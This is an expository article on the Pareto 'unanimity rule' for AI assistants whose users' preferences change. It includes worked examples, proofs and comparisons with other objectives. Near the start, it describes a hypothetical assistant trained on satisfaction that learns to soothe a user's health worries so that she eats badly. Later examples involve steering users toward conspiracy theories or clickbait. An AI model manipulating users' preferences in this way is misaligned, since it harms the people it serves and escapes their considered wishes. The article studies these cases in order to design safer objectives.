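# Choosing only what every self accepts: Pareto unanimity across conflicting reward functions

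## Several selves, several reward functions and what Pareto comparisons say

The unanimity rule is a procedure for choosing on behalf of someone whose points of view conflict. It permits only actions that are at least as good as doing nothing from every point of view. It then discards any permitted action if another is better from at least one point of view and no worse from the rest. Both steps use Pareto comparisons, named after Vilfredo Pareto (1848–1923), which consider only whether each party does better or worse, not by how much. Welfare economists have long compared outcomes for groups of people in this way, and some have done the same for the successive "selves" of a single person. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) combined the two steps into a rule for AI assistants, whose users change their minds, possibly because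 of the assistant. They called the rule ParetoUD, where UD stands for "unambiguous desirability".

In their opening example, a woman called Alice asks her assistant, for health reasons, to help her eat better and to refuse any future requests she makes for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to disregard this and help her order fast food. If the assistant obeys, it breaks an instruction Alice gave for exactly this situation, but if it refuses, it overrules the person who is asking now.

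In a second, more troubling version of the story, the developers have trained the assistant to maximise Alice's future satisfaction. In training it learned that soothing her worries about her health works better than continually encouraging her to eat well, so it soothes her. Alice ends up eating badly, feels fine about it and sincerely endorses what the assistant did, though the Alice who made the first request would have been horrified by the outcome. For Carroll and colleagues, this problem is harder than ordinary disagreement among people because the assistant's conduct helps determine which self Alice becomes, whereas a committee has the same members whatever its chair does.

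Researchers still treat the problem as open. *Constructive Alignment* (2026), for instance, assumes that a system can only estimate a person's true well-being. It also limits how the system may pursue that well-being, including how far it may shift the person's beliefs and whether it may set short-term wants against longer-term values.

### Selves as reward functions

To compare what the assistant might do, one needs some way of writing down what each Alice thinks of it. A reward function is a rule that gives a number to each step of what happens, higher meaning better by that rule's lights. A step consists of a situation, an action and the situation that follows. A policy is a complete plan that lays down what to do in every situation that may arise, so "order whatever she asks for, but check once if it is after midnight" could be part of one. Since nobody knows in advance how events will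 go, a policy earns an expected total: add up the rewards along each possible course of events, then average the totals, weighting each by its probability. In symbols,

$$V_i(\pi)=\sum_{h}P(h\mid\pi)\,\bigl[r_i(h_1)+r_i(h_2)+\dots+r_i(h_n)\bigr]$$

where $\pi$ is the policy, $h$ a possible course of events made up of the steps $h_1$ to $h_n$, $P(h\mid\pi)$ the probability of that course under the policy, and $r_i$ the reward function that does the scoring.

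The label $i$ is fixed, so the same reward function scores every step, including those at which the person will be in another state of mind. The Alice who gave the first instruction gives a low score to a fast-food dinner next month, even though she will want it by then. The later Alice also scores last month's salads. The selves can therefore disagree about every step.

A self is one point of view from which options are better or worse, represented by one reward function. Carroll and colleagues tie selves to what they call cognitive states, which cover preferences, beliefs and emotions. They use such a broad term for a practical reason, which is that methods that infer reward functions from behaviour cannot easily tell a settled value from a craving. If someone who has sworn off doughnuts eats one anyway, such a method would infer that they prefer doughnuts. So the selves may be Alice in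 January and Alice in June, or Alice fed and Alice hungry. Carroll and colleagues are unsure how far to take this, and find it debatable whether a person who declines breakfast because she has just eaten it has changed her reward function at all.

A frame of choice can also supply a reward function, when the way someone asks a question changes the answer. If an assistant has several hypotheses about what its user wants and no observation could tell them apart, each hypothesis supplies a reward function too, even if the user's own preferences don't conflict. Carroll and colleagues note that Regan and Boutilier studied decision problems of this sort in 2010. The selves can also be separate people or principles. A survey, *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), covers methods that give each user a reward function. In *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*,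 Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) treat each written principle for a chatbot, such as being helpful or avoiding toxic language, as a voter that compares the chatbot's answers.

The arithmetic is the same in all these cases, but the moral weight of an objection differs, because making Alice's later self worse off affects Alice, while setting aside a hypothesis does not wrong the hypothesis. Even for a single person, the word "self" needs care. Carroll and colleagues concede that their use of it is vague and arguably misleading, and recall that Jon Elster criticised the economist Thomas Schelling for the same usage in the 1980s.

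### Dominance, efficiency and improvement

This example has two selves and five policies. Policy N, which is to do nothing, is the baseline for measuring improvement. The numbers are expected totals.

| Option | Self 1 | Self 2 | Unanimous improvement on N? | Efficient? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N (do nothing) | 4 | 4 | only trivially, as a tie with itself | no |
| A | 12 | 3 | no | yes |
| B | 3 | 9 | no | yes |
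| C | 5 | 6 | yes | yes |
| D | 5 | 5 | yes | no |

Here self 1 likes policy A best and self 2 likes policy B best. Carroll and colleagues call such a problem normatively ambiguous, meaning that no policy is optimal under every reward function.

One option Pareto-dominates another if no self ranks it lower and at least one self ranks it higher. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) gives the standard formal version for policies scored on several objectives, in which $\pi$ dominates $\pi'$ when $J^{(m)}(\pi)\ge J^{(m)}(\pi')$ for every objective $m$ and $J^{(k)}(\pi)>J^{(k)}(\pi')$ for at least one objective $k$. C dominates D because self 1 scores both at 5 and self 2 scores C one point higher. Some writers call this weak dominance, as opposed to strict dominance, which requires every self to rank the winner higher. C strictly dominates N, since self 1 scores them 5 and 4 and self 2 scores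 them 6 and 4, but it does not strictly dominate D, because self 1 is indifferent. Economists who study changing selves often use the strict version. *Commitment and Welfare* (Caliendo and Findley, 2014) defines it over the "time-dated selves" of one person, where one plan dominates another only if the person would rate it higher from the perspective of every date.

An option is Pareto efficient if no available option dominates it. A and B are efficient because A is self 1's sole favorite and B is self 2's, so replacing either would make one self worse off. C is also efficient. Self 1 prefers only A to C, but A gives self 2 three fewer points than C does. Self 2 prefers only B to C, but B gives self 1 two fewer points. D and N are not efficient, because C dominates D, and both C and D dominate N.

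Trained systems can violate efficiency, even though it only forbids picking an option when another is better for somebody and worse for nobody. Hollender and Kraiczy cite a 2024 result about reward models, which learn from pairwise comparisons to score a chatbot's answers. Even the best-fitting simple linear model can give the higher score to an answer that is both less helpful and more toxic than its rival.

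A unanimous improvement is a policy that every self ranks at least as high as the baseline. Carroll and colleagues took the idea from game theory, where a deal is "individually rational" if no party would do better by walking away. With N as the baseline, C and D qualify, but A and B do not, because A lowers self 2's reward from 4 to 3 and B lowers self 1's by the same amount. Since ties count, doing nothing is always a unanimous improvement on itself, so at least one policy qualifies however much the selves disagree.

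An option can be efficient without being a unanimous improvement, and the reverse. A and B are efficient but leave at least one self worse off than inaction would. D leaves no self worse off but is inefficient. Only C is both efficient and a gain over N, so the unanimity rule chooses it. Efficiency depends on the other options on the menu, while unanimous improvement depends on a single fixed baseline. If N and C were removed, D would become efficient. If N were replaced by a baseline worth 5 to self 1 and 7 to self 2, C would no longer be an improvement. In both cases, the option's value to each self would stay the same.

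A plan can be Pareto-optimal without making every self better off than they would otherwise be, though the term sounds as if everybody must gain. A small model by Caliendo and Findley shows this. Someone plants a tree. At the next date it bears a fruit, which she can eat at once or leave until the date after, when it will taste twice as good. Each self counts its own eating in full and any later eating at 40 per cent. The self who plants the tree wants the fruit left to ripen, since she values that at 0.8 and eating it unripe at 0.4. The self who later faces the unripe fruit gets 1 by eating it and only 0.8 by waiting, so she eats it. Waiting is Pareto-optimal because any other choice would be worse for the planter, but it makes the later self worse off than she would be if she ate the fruit unripe, as she would otherwise do.

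### Pairs that Pareto comparisons leave unranked

Five options make ten pairs. Dominance ranks three of them (C over N, D over N and C over D) and leaves the other seven unranked. Econlib's *The Poverty of Social Choice* describes the Pareto criterion as incomplete in this sense, since it does not attempt to order all possible situations. Dominance does not rank Alice's two options either, because earlier Alice prefers refusal to the fast-food order and later Alice prefers the order to refusal.

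An unranked pair is different from a tie. Suppose A's reward for self 1 rises from 12 to 13, while its reward for self 2 stays at 3. The new version dominates the original. If A and B had been tied, the improved A should now beat B, but self 2 still prefers B by six points, so the pair remains unranked. It would therefore be a mistake to treat unranked options as equally good, for instance by tossing a coin between A and N. Choosing A over N would gain self 1 eight points and lose self 2 one, and the Pareto comparison doesn't determine how much those amounts matter.

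To decide it, one would need to judge whether self 1's gain is larger or smaller than self 2's loss. The table puts 12 in one column and 9 in another, but it does not establish that a point in the first column is worth a point in the second. Multiplying all of self 2's scores by ten would not change the dominance relations, the efficient options or the unanimous improvements, since these depend only on the order within each column. A rule that added the columns, however, would switch from A to B. For Carroll and colleagues, the main advantage of asking only for Pareto efficiency is that the values different selves assign "do not have to be on the same scale".

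How large an advantage this is depends on an old dispute about whether utilities can be compared between people. The economist Kenneth Arrow held that "interpersonal comparison of utilities has no meaning", as quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* entry. Amartya Sen replied that someone who ranks social outcomes by how good they are may be justified in using more than orderings alone, and may even need to. Sen also complained that economists had considered only full comparability and none, and his *Interpersonal Aggregation and Partial Comparability* (1970) works out the cases in between. For example, we might not know whether a point for self 1 is worth half as much as a point for self 2 or twice as much, but still be confident that eight points for self 1 outweigh one for self 2.

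The Nobel Prize's 1998 *Award ceremony speech* for Sen says that not comparing welfare between people avoids a difficult philosophical issue but also makes it impossible to draw any interesting conclusion about inequality. The same limitation applies to selves. If a policy leaves one self flourishing and another barely above the baseline, a pure Pareto comparison cannot show that the gap is unfair.

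Carroll and colleagues point out that philosophers and economists contest comparisons between times as well as between people. Perhaps it is still reasonable to hope that comparison is easier within a single life for moods an hour apart, since the same person remembers being hungry and being fed. That hope looks weaker for selves separated by thirty years or by a religious conversion.

### Two meanings of "oppose"

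Self 1 prefers A to C, and self 2 prefers B to C, but both prefer C to doing nothing. Reporting that both selves oppose C would therefore be badly misleading.

A self can oppose an action in two senses. In the strong sense, it prefers the baseline and would veto the action if it could, as Self 2 would veto A. In the weak sense, it only prefers some other action, as both selves do with C. By definition, no self opposes a unanimous improvement in the strong sense. Every self may oppose one in the weak sense, and usually will where tastes differ much. C's efficiency guarantees only that the selves do not both prefer the same alternative to C, because that alternative would dominate it.

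Carroll and colleagues give an example in which the disappointment is mild. Taylor cannot decide whether to become a cook or a teacher, and an assistant could persuade Taylor of either or leave Taylor undecided. Whether Taylor became a cook or a teacher, that future self would prefer their own career but would still take the other over staying undecided. The present Taylor likes the two careers equally and also prefers either to staying undecided. Each career is therefore a unanimous improvement over indecision, and each is Pareto efficient, but whichever one the assistant encourages, one of Taylor's possible selves would have preferred the other.

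The fruit tree example is sharper when the tree bears a second fruit. There are now three dates after the planting, and the self at the first of them faces the same temptation as before. If everyone eats immediately, she counts her own fruit as 1 and her successor's as 0.4, for a total of 1.4. If everyone waits, she eats nothing herself and counts two ripe fruits at 0.8 each, for a total of 1.6. She would most like to eat now and have her successor wait, for a total of 1.8. She therefore wants an exception to the plan of waiting, but she still prefers that plan to what will happen without it, which is everyone eating immediately. The same holds for the self at the second date, and the planter and the last self gain outright. All four selves therefore prefer the plan of waiting, although with a single fruit one of them preferred that everyone eat immediately. Caliendo and Findley prove that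 in this model all the selves prefer waiting once there are enough dates, and with these numbers it takes three.

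## The unanimity rule step by step

The example above gave the totals for its two selves and five policies. An assistant has to calculate such totals from how its actions affect the world and the person. Carroll and colleagues therefore define the unanimity rule within a decision model in which the person's reward function can change.

### The decision model

Researchers who train AI systems by reward usually describe the task as a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of situations (called states), a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the present state and the action, and a single reward function. Carroll and colleagues extend it to people who change, and call the result a dynamic-reward Markov decision process:

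$$M=\langle S,\Theta,A,T,R_\theta\rangle$$

$S$ is the set of states of the outside world, $A$ is the set of actions, and $\Theta$ is the set of cognitive states the person could be in. Each $\theta$ has its own reward function $R_\theta(s,a,s')$, which scores taking action $a$ in state $s$ and arriving in $s'$. The transition function $T(s_{t+1},\theta_{t+1}\mid s_t,\theta_t,a_t)$ gives the probability of the next state and the next cognitive state together. The next cognitive state depends on the action $a_t$, so the assistant can change the person's mind, but it also depends on $s_t$ and $\theta_t$, so the person can change without the assistant. The process runs for a fixed horizon of $H$ steps.

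In the model, the cognitive state a person is in affects what happens next. Each cognitive state also supplies a score for every step, as each of Alice's selves did. In one of the paper's examples, Bob wants never to see conspiracy theories, even if he comes to believe them. If he came to believe them, he would want always to see them, even if he later stopped believing.

Carroll and colleagues argue that even if an ordinary Markov decision process includes the cognitive state in its state and uses a single reward function, someone must still decide whose opinion counts for which step. The most obvious choice is to have each self score the moments at which it exists. This is called real-time reward, and it is one of eight objectives the paper compares. The unanimity rule requires more information, such as the sceptical Bob's score for an evening that only the believing Bob would live through.

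The baseline is the policy $\pi_{\text{noop}}$, which takes the action $a_{\text{noop}}$ (doing nothing) at every step. The person may still change under this policy, because people change anyway, so the comparison is with the life the person would have had without the assistant. Other policies may choose an action based on the state, the person's cognitive state and the number of steps left.

Let $V_\theta(\pi)$ be the expected total of policy $\pi$ when $R_\theta$ scores every step. A policy is optimal for $\theta$ if no other has a higher $V_\theta$. Normative ambiguity, described earlier, then means that the sets of optimal policies have no member in common:

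$$\bigcap_{\theta\in\Theta}\arg\max_{\pi}V_\theta(\pi)=\varnothing$$

An ordinary Markov decision process is the special case with one reward function, so it cannot be ambiguous in this sense. A process with more than one can be ambiguous but need not be. Bob's case is ambiguous because his two reward functions favour opposite policies.

### Two definitions and a procedure

Definition 9 in the paper states what it takes to be a unanimous improvement, or "unambiguously desirable". A policy $\pi$ qualifies if

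$$V_\theta(\pi)\ge V_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}})\quad\text{for every }\theta\in\Theta.$$

Let $\Pi_{UD}$ be the set of policies that qualify. Definition 10 then applies Pareto efficiency inside this set: a policy in $\Pi_{UD}$ is efficient if no other policy in $\Pi_{UD}$ dominates it. The unanimity rule is to choose a policy that meets both definitions. As a procedure, it goes like this:

1. For each policy and each reward function, work out the expected total over all $H$ steps.
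2. Keep the policies whose total is at least as high as that of inaction under every reward function.
3. From those, discard every policy that another of them dominates.
4. If several policies remain, choose any of them.

Step 2 compares totals, so a plan can pass even if it includes steps that no self likes. Suppose an assistant coaches someone through two weeks of physiotherapy. Compared with inaction, every self loses three points in the first week and gains five in the second. Over a two-week horizon the plan is a unanimous improvement, since each self gains two points in total, but over a one-week horizon every self would veto it.

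When a problem is not ambiguous, the procedure keeps only the policies that are optimal for every self. Such a policy is at least as good as inaction for every self, so it passes step 2. It also dominates any policy that is less than optimal for some self, so step 3 removes those policies.

### Why the survivors are efficient overall

In step 3 a policy competes only with other unanimous improvements, so one might worry that some policy outside the set dominates the winner. A short proof rules this out. Suppose that $\pi$ survives step 3 and that some policy $\pi'$, from anywhere, dominates it. Then for every $\theta$

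$$V_\theta(\pi')\ge V_\theta(\pi)\ge V_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}}).$$

The first inequality holds because $\pi'$ dominates $\pi$, and the second because $\pi$ passed step 2. So $\pi'$ is also at least as good as inaction for every self, which puts it in $\Pi_{UD}$. But then step 3 would have discarded $\pi$, contrary to the assumption.

The two filters can therefore run in either order. Among the five policies in the earlier table, discarding dominated policies first leaves A, B and C, and comparing those with N then removes A and B, leaving C. Comparing with N first leaves N, C and D, and discarding dominated policies then removes N and D, again leaving C.

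The rule always leaves at least one policy to choose from, at least when there are finitely many policies. Inaction passes step 2 because it ties with itself. If some policy dominates inaction, that policy also passes step 2, and we can move to it and repeat the check. Each move raises at least one self's total and lowers no one's, so the search never returns to an earlier policy. Since there are finitely many policies, the search must end, and it can only end at an efficient one.

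Carroll and colleagues rely on these facts to express the rule as a single quantity to maximise, for cases where the reward functions can be listed:

$$\max_{\pi}\;PE(\pi)+\sum_{\theta\in\Theta}\mathbb{I}\bigl(V_\theta(\pi)\ge V_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}})\bigr)$$

$PE(\pi)$ is 1 if $\pi$ is efficient among all policies and 0 otherwise. The indicator $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 if the inequality in its brackets holds and 0 otherwise, so the sum counts the selves that rank the policy at least as high as inaction. With $|\Theta|$ reward functions, no policy can score more than $|\Theta|+1$. An efficient unanimous improvement reaches that maximum, and since one always exists, every policy that maximises the expression is both efficient and a unanimous improvement.

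The running example has two selves, so the maximum score is 3. C reaches it, with one point for efficiency and one from each self. The others each score 2, because A and B satisfy only one self each and N and D are inefficient.

Scores below the maximum are therefore a poor way to compare policies. Policy A, which leaves self 2 worse off, ties with doing nothing. With a hundred selves, an efficient policy that ruins one would score 100, and so would inaction if another policy dominated it. The size of the loss doesn't affect the score. An algorithm that only approximately maximises the formula could produce a policy that breaks the rule's only guarantee, so the formula is better as a compact definition than as a training target.

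### Policies that leave everyone indifferent

Definition 9 requires only "at least as high", so a policy passes even if no self gains from it. Step 3 may then remove such a policy, depending on whether inaction is efficient.

If some policy dominates inaction, it also dominates every policy that ties with inaction for all selves. Step 3 therefore discards inaction and those policies, and each survivor makes at least one self better off than inaction would. If nothing dominates inaction, the only survivors are inaction and the policies that tie with it for all selves, because a unanimous improvement that raised any self's total would dominate inaction.

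In that second case no self has a reason to want the assistant to act, yet the rule permits it to. For example, the assistant could gradually change someone's taste in music if every reward function gave the result exactly the same total as leaving the person alone. Exact indifference may be rare in people, but it is probably more common in reward functions inferred from behaviour, because these give equal scores to outcomes that differ only in something the inference method missed. A designer could add a step that chooses inaction whenever it passes the rule, but neither definition includes one.

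### Taylor's career, worked through

In the career choice described earlier, the procedure recommends action. The horizon is a single step, and the three selves rank the results as follows.

| Self | Stay undecided | Become a cook | Become a teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undecided Taylor | last | joint first | joint first |
| Taylor the cook | last | first | second |
| Taylor the teacher | last | second | first |

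The problem is normatively ambiguous, because neither career comes first in all three rows. Step 2 keeps all three options, because both careers beat indecision in every row and indecision ties with itself. Step 3 discards indecision, which both careers dominate, but keeps both careers, because Taylor the cook and Taylor the teacher rank them in opposite orders. Under the indicator formula, each career scores 4, the maximum for three selves, and indecision scores 3.

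Carroll and colleagues point out that two simpler objectives, maximizing real-time reward and maximizing reward under the person's initial reward function, also allow either career here. Because the example has only one step, both use the undecided Taylor's reward function, which rates the careers equally. In most of the paper's other examples, the unanimity rule is much more cautious than either objective.

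Both careers pass step 2 in the example because every self prefers either one to indecision. Suppose instead that Taylor the cook would rather have stayed undecided than become a teacher, and the other rankings stay as they are. Teaching now fails step 2. Cooking still passes, because Taylor the teacher prefers it to indecision, so the rule recommends cooking, the first choice of the less accommodating self. If Taylor the teacher also preferred indecision to cooking, both careers would fail and Taylor would stay undecided.

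### Lotteries

So far each policy has named a definite option, but a policy may also leave something to chance. In the running example, the assistant could choose A with probability $p$ and B otherwise. The expected totals are then weighted averages:

$$V_1=12p+3(1-p)=3+9p,\qquad V_2=3p+9(1-p)=9-6p$$

With $p=0.4$, each self expects 6.6. Policy C gives them 5 and 6, so the lottery dominates C, which was the rule's only choice without lotteries. Every lottery that picks A with probability between 2/9 and 1/2 also dominates C.

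Self 1 does at least as well as under inaction when $3+9p\ge4$, which means $p\ge1/9$. Self 2 does so when $9-6p\ge4$, which means $p\le5/6$. Every lottery in that range is a unanimous improvement in expectation. Each is also efficient, because raising $p$ helps self 1 and hurts self 2. At either end of the range, one self expects exactly 4, the same as from inaction, and the other gets all the benefit.

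Neither A nor B passes step 2 alone, but the lottery must end in one of them. Self 2 gets 3 if it ends in A, and self 1 gets 3 if it ends in B, which is one point less than either would get if the assistant had done nothing.

Carroll and colleagues say the rule guarantees "by construction" that no self is harmed. That is correct for expected totals, which are what the definitions compare, but not for actual outcomes. Even without the coin, advice to start a business or have an operation can raise every self's expected total and still turn out badly for some of them.

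A stricter rule could require that no possible result leave a self worse off than inaction would. This would rule out the lotteries between A and B, so C would be chosen again. Both selves would then give up expected reward, since each expects more from the lottery with $p=0.4$ than from C. The usual defence of a gamble between people is that the loser agreed to it while the odds were good. This defence is weaker for selves, because a designer calculated that the gamble was in their interest and none of them agreed to it. The person may also go on to live as the self that lost. For Taylor, the choice between the two rules makes no difference, since a coin toss between cooking and teaching can only produce results that all three selves prefer to indecision.

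The assistant also has to know more when lotteries are allowed. If every policy has a certain result, it needs only the order of the options within each self's column. Suppose self 1's total for B falls from 3 to −50. The order does not change, so without lotteries the rule still selects C. But self 1 now accepts a lottery between A and B only if the probability of A is at least 27/31 (about 0.87), and self 2 still refuses any probability above 5/6 (about 0.83), so no lottery between A and B passes any longer. With lotteries, the assistant therefore needs to know the size of the gaps within each column, but it still does not need to compare one self's points with another's.

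### Participation constraints

Individual rationality, the game theory idea that inspired Definition 9, is also called the participation constraint or voluntary participation. Game theorists usually impose it when they design an auction or a contract. If a woman would sell her bicycle for 100 euros or more and a buyer would pay up to 150, any price in between satisfies both constraints. None of those prices dominates another, since a higher price is better for her and worse for the buyer. The constraints determine which deals are possible but not how the gains are divided, just as the unanimity rule leaves the choice between A and B open.

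Unlike the buyer and seller, the selves cannot walk away, so the designer has to impose the constraint on their behalf, using estimates of what each would accept.

The timing differs as well. Carroll and colleagues describe individual rationality as a question of whether any party to an ongoing deal would ever prefer to defect, but Definition 9 tests the plan only once, from the start, in expectation. Game theorists distinguish *ex ante* participation, judged before the random outcome is known, from *ex post* participation, judged afterwards. The lottery with $p=0.4$ satisfies the *ex ante* condition but violates the *ex post* one. An assistant can perhaps make up for this by committing itself to a plan more firmly than a person could, but the paper notes that this assumes the person cannot switch it off. If they can, only the self that exists at the time is able to defect, not past selves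 or those that never come to exist.

The rule also resembles a test from the ethics of nudging, the practice of steering people's choices without forcing them. L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein proposed that a nudge is legitimate if the person afterwards judges themselves better off. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew objected that an illegitimate nudge could produce that judgement by changing what the person values. He suggested the stronger condition that the person judge the nudge beneficial both before and after it. Carroll and colleagues regard Definition 9 as generalising Pettigrew's condition from single nudges to plans of many steps. The judgements differ slightly, though, because Pettigrew's condition uses an overall view in which the person already gives some weight to their values at other times, while Definition 9 uses every reward function separately.

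### Choosing among the survivors

When several policies remain, Carroll and colleagues let the designer choose among them arbitrarily. They suggest that later research might improve on this with a method from social choice theory, for example one that shares the gains over inaction fairly among the selves. In the running example with lotteries, natural options include maximising the sum of the two gains, their product (as in John Nash's bargaining solution), or the smaller of the two.

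| What to maximise | Probability of A | Self 1's total | Self 2's total | Probability of A if self 2's points are multiplied by ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of gains | 0.83 | 10.5 | 4 | 0.11 |
| Smaller gain | 0.40 | 6.6 | 6.6 | 0.74 |
| Product of gains | 0.47 | 7.25 | 6.17 | 0.47 |

The first method gives the whole benefit to self 1, and a change in self 2's units transfers it all to self 2. The second divides the gains equally only if a point means the same for both selves. The lottery with the largest product doesn't depend on the units, because multiplying one self's gains by ten multiplies every product by ten. Like dominance, the product method therefore requires no comparison between selves. That doesn't make it fair, since someone who thinks selves can be compared may want to give more to the self in greater need.

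In preliminary work, the same researchers considered replacing the unanimity rule with an objective based on sums, products or the worst-off self. They had the impression that these objectives would not necessarily lead to better kinds of influence than the eight in the paper. Even if such methods are unsuitable as complete objectives, they can still break ties among the options that pass the unanimity rule, because each of those options is already a unanimous improvement.

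Leaving the tie to arbitrary choice also has a practical weakness. A company could send every undecided Taylor to the cookery school that pays it a commission and still follow the rule, because both careers are efficient unanimous improvements.

### Computing the answer

Carroll and colleagues mostly set computation aside. They expect standard techniques to handle most of their eight objectives, but name the unanimity rule as one of the two that may be hardest to optimise. They add that the rule may be too cautious to be attractive in practice anyway.

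For a small problem with known probabilities, the calculation is not especially difficult. Give each self any positive weight $w_\theta$ and solve

$$\max_{\pi}\sum_{\theta}w_\theta V_\theta(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad V_\theta(\pi)\ge V_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}})\text{ for every }\theta.$$

The constraints implement step 2. The solution is also efficient, since any policy that dominated it would satisfy the constraints and have a larger weighted sum. If policies may involve chance, this is a linear programme, because each $V_\theta$ is the sum of fixed rewards multiplied by the probabilities of the steps that earn them. Computers solve such problems routinely. The weights compare the selves, but they affect only which surviving policy is chosen.

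Obtaining the inputs is the harder part. The paper assumes that the assistant knows every reward function and how the person moves between them. It sketches a way to learn these from many people by grouping those in the same cognitive state, inferring one reward function for each group, and estimating from records how people move between states. This requires that different people can share a cognitive state, that they change in the same ways, that the data cover every state that matters, and that there is a way to tell which state someone is in.

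Errors would accumulate too. Suppose a policy improves on inaction for each of fifty selves, and each estimated comparison is right 95 per cent of the time, independently of the others. All fifty will be right only about 8 per cent of the time, so the assistant would nearly always reject a policy it should keep.

### Later discussion of the rule

Some more recent papers ask which of a person's changing preferences an AI should follow. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) examines people whose moral judgements shifted over repeated sessions and argues that the answer depends on why they shifted. Some participants came to rely on fewer features of the scenarios. If they had stopped weighing all the information, one could argue for following their earlier judgements, but if their views had settled, there is a stronger case for following the later ones. The unanimity rule doesn't require knowing why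 the judgements shifted, because it gives both the earlier and the later self a veto. The drawback is that a careless judgement can block as much as a carefully considered one.

*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) uses the decision model to represent preference change and AI influence explicitly. It treats rewarding an AI for actions against users' "true" preferences as an alignment failure. Carroll and colleagues doubt that a person has a single true reward function, or that anyone could access it if it existed. The unanimity rule does not need one because it works with whatever reward functions the person might have.

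*Constructive Alignment* calls the unanimity rule "highly conservative" because inaction always counts as unambiguously desirable, and it concludes that the rule would probably often recommend inaction in real situations. The conclusion may well be right, but it doesn't follow from that reason. Inaction always passes step 2, but step 3 discards it whenever another unanimous improvement is better for somebody, as in Taylor's case. The rule recommends inaction alone only if every policy that would help one self would leave another worse off.

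## Why the rule often recommends doing nothing

The case of Bob and the conspiracy theories, described earlier, meets this condition. At each step the assistant can do nothing, which leaves Bob as his natural self or returns him to it, or show him conspiracy theories, which makes him a believer. Carroll and colleagues give the two selves these scores for each step:

| Self | Do nothing | Show conspiracy theories |
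|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob | 10 | −100 |
| Believing Bob | −100 | 100 |

Since each self scores every step, a policy's total depends only on how many of the $H$ steps go to conspiracy theories. If the expected number is $m$, the totals are

$$V_{\text{natural}}=10(H-m)-100m=10H-110m$$

$$V_{\text{believing}}=-100(H-m)+100m=-100H+200m$$

Inaction means $m=0$. Each conspiracy step leaves natural Bob 110 points worse off than inaction, so he vetoes every policy with $m$ above zero, even one with a one-in-a-million chance of a single step. This holds whenever the step comes and whatever Bob's state of mind at the time. Inaction is the only unanimous improvement, so the rule chooses it.

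In the running example, a lottery between A and B avoided two vetoes, but a similar lottery can't work for Bob because one of his two options is inaction. Any mixture of doing nothing and showing conspiracy theories gives natural Bob a total between those of the two pure policies, and doing nothing already gives him the higher total. To get his agreement, the assistant would need a third action that he likes.

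The size of believing Bob's gain doesn't matter. Even if he scored conspiracy theories at a million instead of 100, natural Bob's veto would still stand. One advantage of ignoring size is that natural Bob gains nothing by exaggerating his loss, since losing a single point is enough to block the policy. Carroll and colleagues point out that under an objective that adds up points, natural Bob would have a reason to exaggerate his penalty, believing Bob would have a reason to respond by exaggerating his reward, and so on without end.

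### The verdicts in five test cases

Carroll and colleagues compare the unanimity rule with seven other objectives. One is real-time reward, described earlier. The other six work as follows:

- Final reward has the last self score everything that happened.
- Initial reward has the first self score everything.
- Natural shifts reward scores each step by the selves the person would probably have had at that point without the assistant.
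- Constrained real-time reward maximises real-time reward, but only among policies under which the person changes just as they would have anyway.
- Myopic reward looks one step ahead and uses the present self's scores.
- Privileged reward uses the scores of one self picked by the designer.

Besides Bob, the test cases are a man who longs to be a poet but would dislike the life, a reader who enjoys clickbait now but will later be disillusioned by it, a tired woman with an AI personal trainer, and a man whom an assistant could get to drink more water by making him worry. The table shows the choice under each objective for the person's initial state of mind. The marks come from Carroll and colleagues, who use ✓ for desirable behaviour, ✗ for undesirable and ? for hard to assess. They also use ~✓, which seems to be a weaker ✓.

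| Objective | Conspiracy | Poet | Clickbait | Trainer | Water |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimity rule | nothing ✓ | nothing ✓ | news ✓ | nothing ~✓ | aim for 3 units ? |
| Constrained real-time | nothing ✓ | nothing ✓ | news ✓ | nothing ~✓ | nothing ~✓ |
| Real-time | influence ✗ | nothing ✓ | news, clickbait at the last step ✓ | nudge ? | nothing ~✓ |
| Final | influence ✗ | influence until the last step ✗ | news ✓ | nudge ? | nothing ~✓ |
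| Initial | nothing ✓ | influence ✗ | clickbait ✗ | nothing ~✓ | aim for 3 units ? |
| Natural shifts | nothing ✓ | influence ✗ | clickbait ✗ | nothing ~✓ | aim for 3 units ? |
| Myopic | nothing ✓ | influence ✗ | clickbait ✗ | nothing ~✓ | aim for 4 units ✗ |
| Privileged (depends on the self picked) | nothing ✓ or influence ✗ | nothing ✓ or influence ✗ | news ✓ or clickbait ✗ | nothing ~✓ or nudge ? | aim for 3 or 4 units ? |

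In the clickbait case, the unanimity rule recommends serving news, which Carroll and colleagues count as inaction because they expect a recommender based on upvotes, such as Reddit's, to serve news by default. They call this choice of default somewhat arbitrary. If clickbait had been the default, the reader who is not yet disillusioned would have vetoed the switch to news, and the rule would have recommended clickbait.

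The rule therefore recommends doing nothing in four of the five cases and recommends action only in the water case. Its recommendations stay the same if the assistant replans at every step, while those of several other objectives change.

Only the unanimity rule and constrained real-time reward receive no ✗, and the latter does nothing in all five cases. This is weaker evidence for caution than it looks, because Carroll and colleagues built their examples to show that each objective can fail. In most of them the available influence is harmful or dubious, so an objective that seldom acts is bound to do well. Taylor's career choice, where the rule does act, is not among the five. The marks are also judgements, which Carroll and colleagues expect some readers to dispute.

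### Each new self can only remove options

Five invented cases can't establish how often the rule would do nothing elsewhere, but its definition gives a general reason to expect inaction when there are many selves. If the designer adds a self $\theta'$ to the list, the new set of unanimous improvements is

$$\Pi_{UD}^{\text{new}}=\Pi_{UD}\cap\{\pi: V_{\theta'}(\pi)\ge V_{\theta'}(\pi_{\text{noop}})\}$$

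Adding another self can shrink the set of options that every self accepts or leave it unchanged, but it can never enlarge it. So the rule can become more restrictive if the designer distinguishes more finely between states of mind, or plans over a period long enough for the person to pass through more of them.

An extra reward function can still widen the final choice, because it also makes it harder for one policy to dominate another, as Carroll and colleagues note. In the running example, C dominated D. Suppose a third self scores inaction at 4, C at 5 and D at 6. Both policies still pass, but C no longer dominates D, so the rule permits either. If the third self instead scored both at 3, only inaction would remain.

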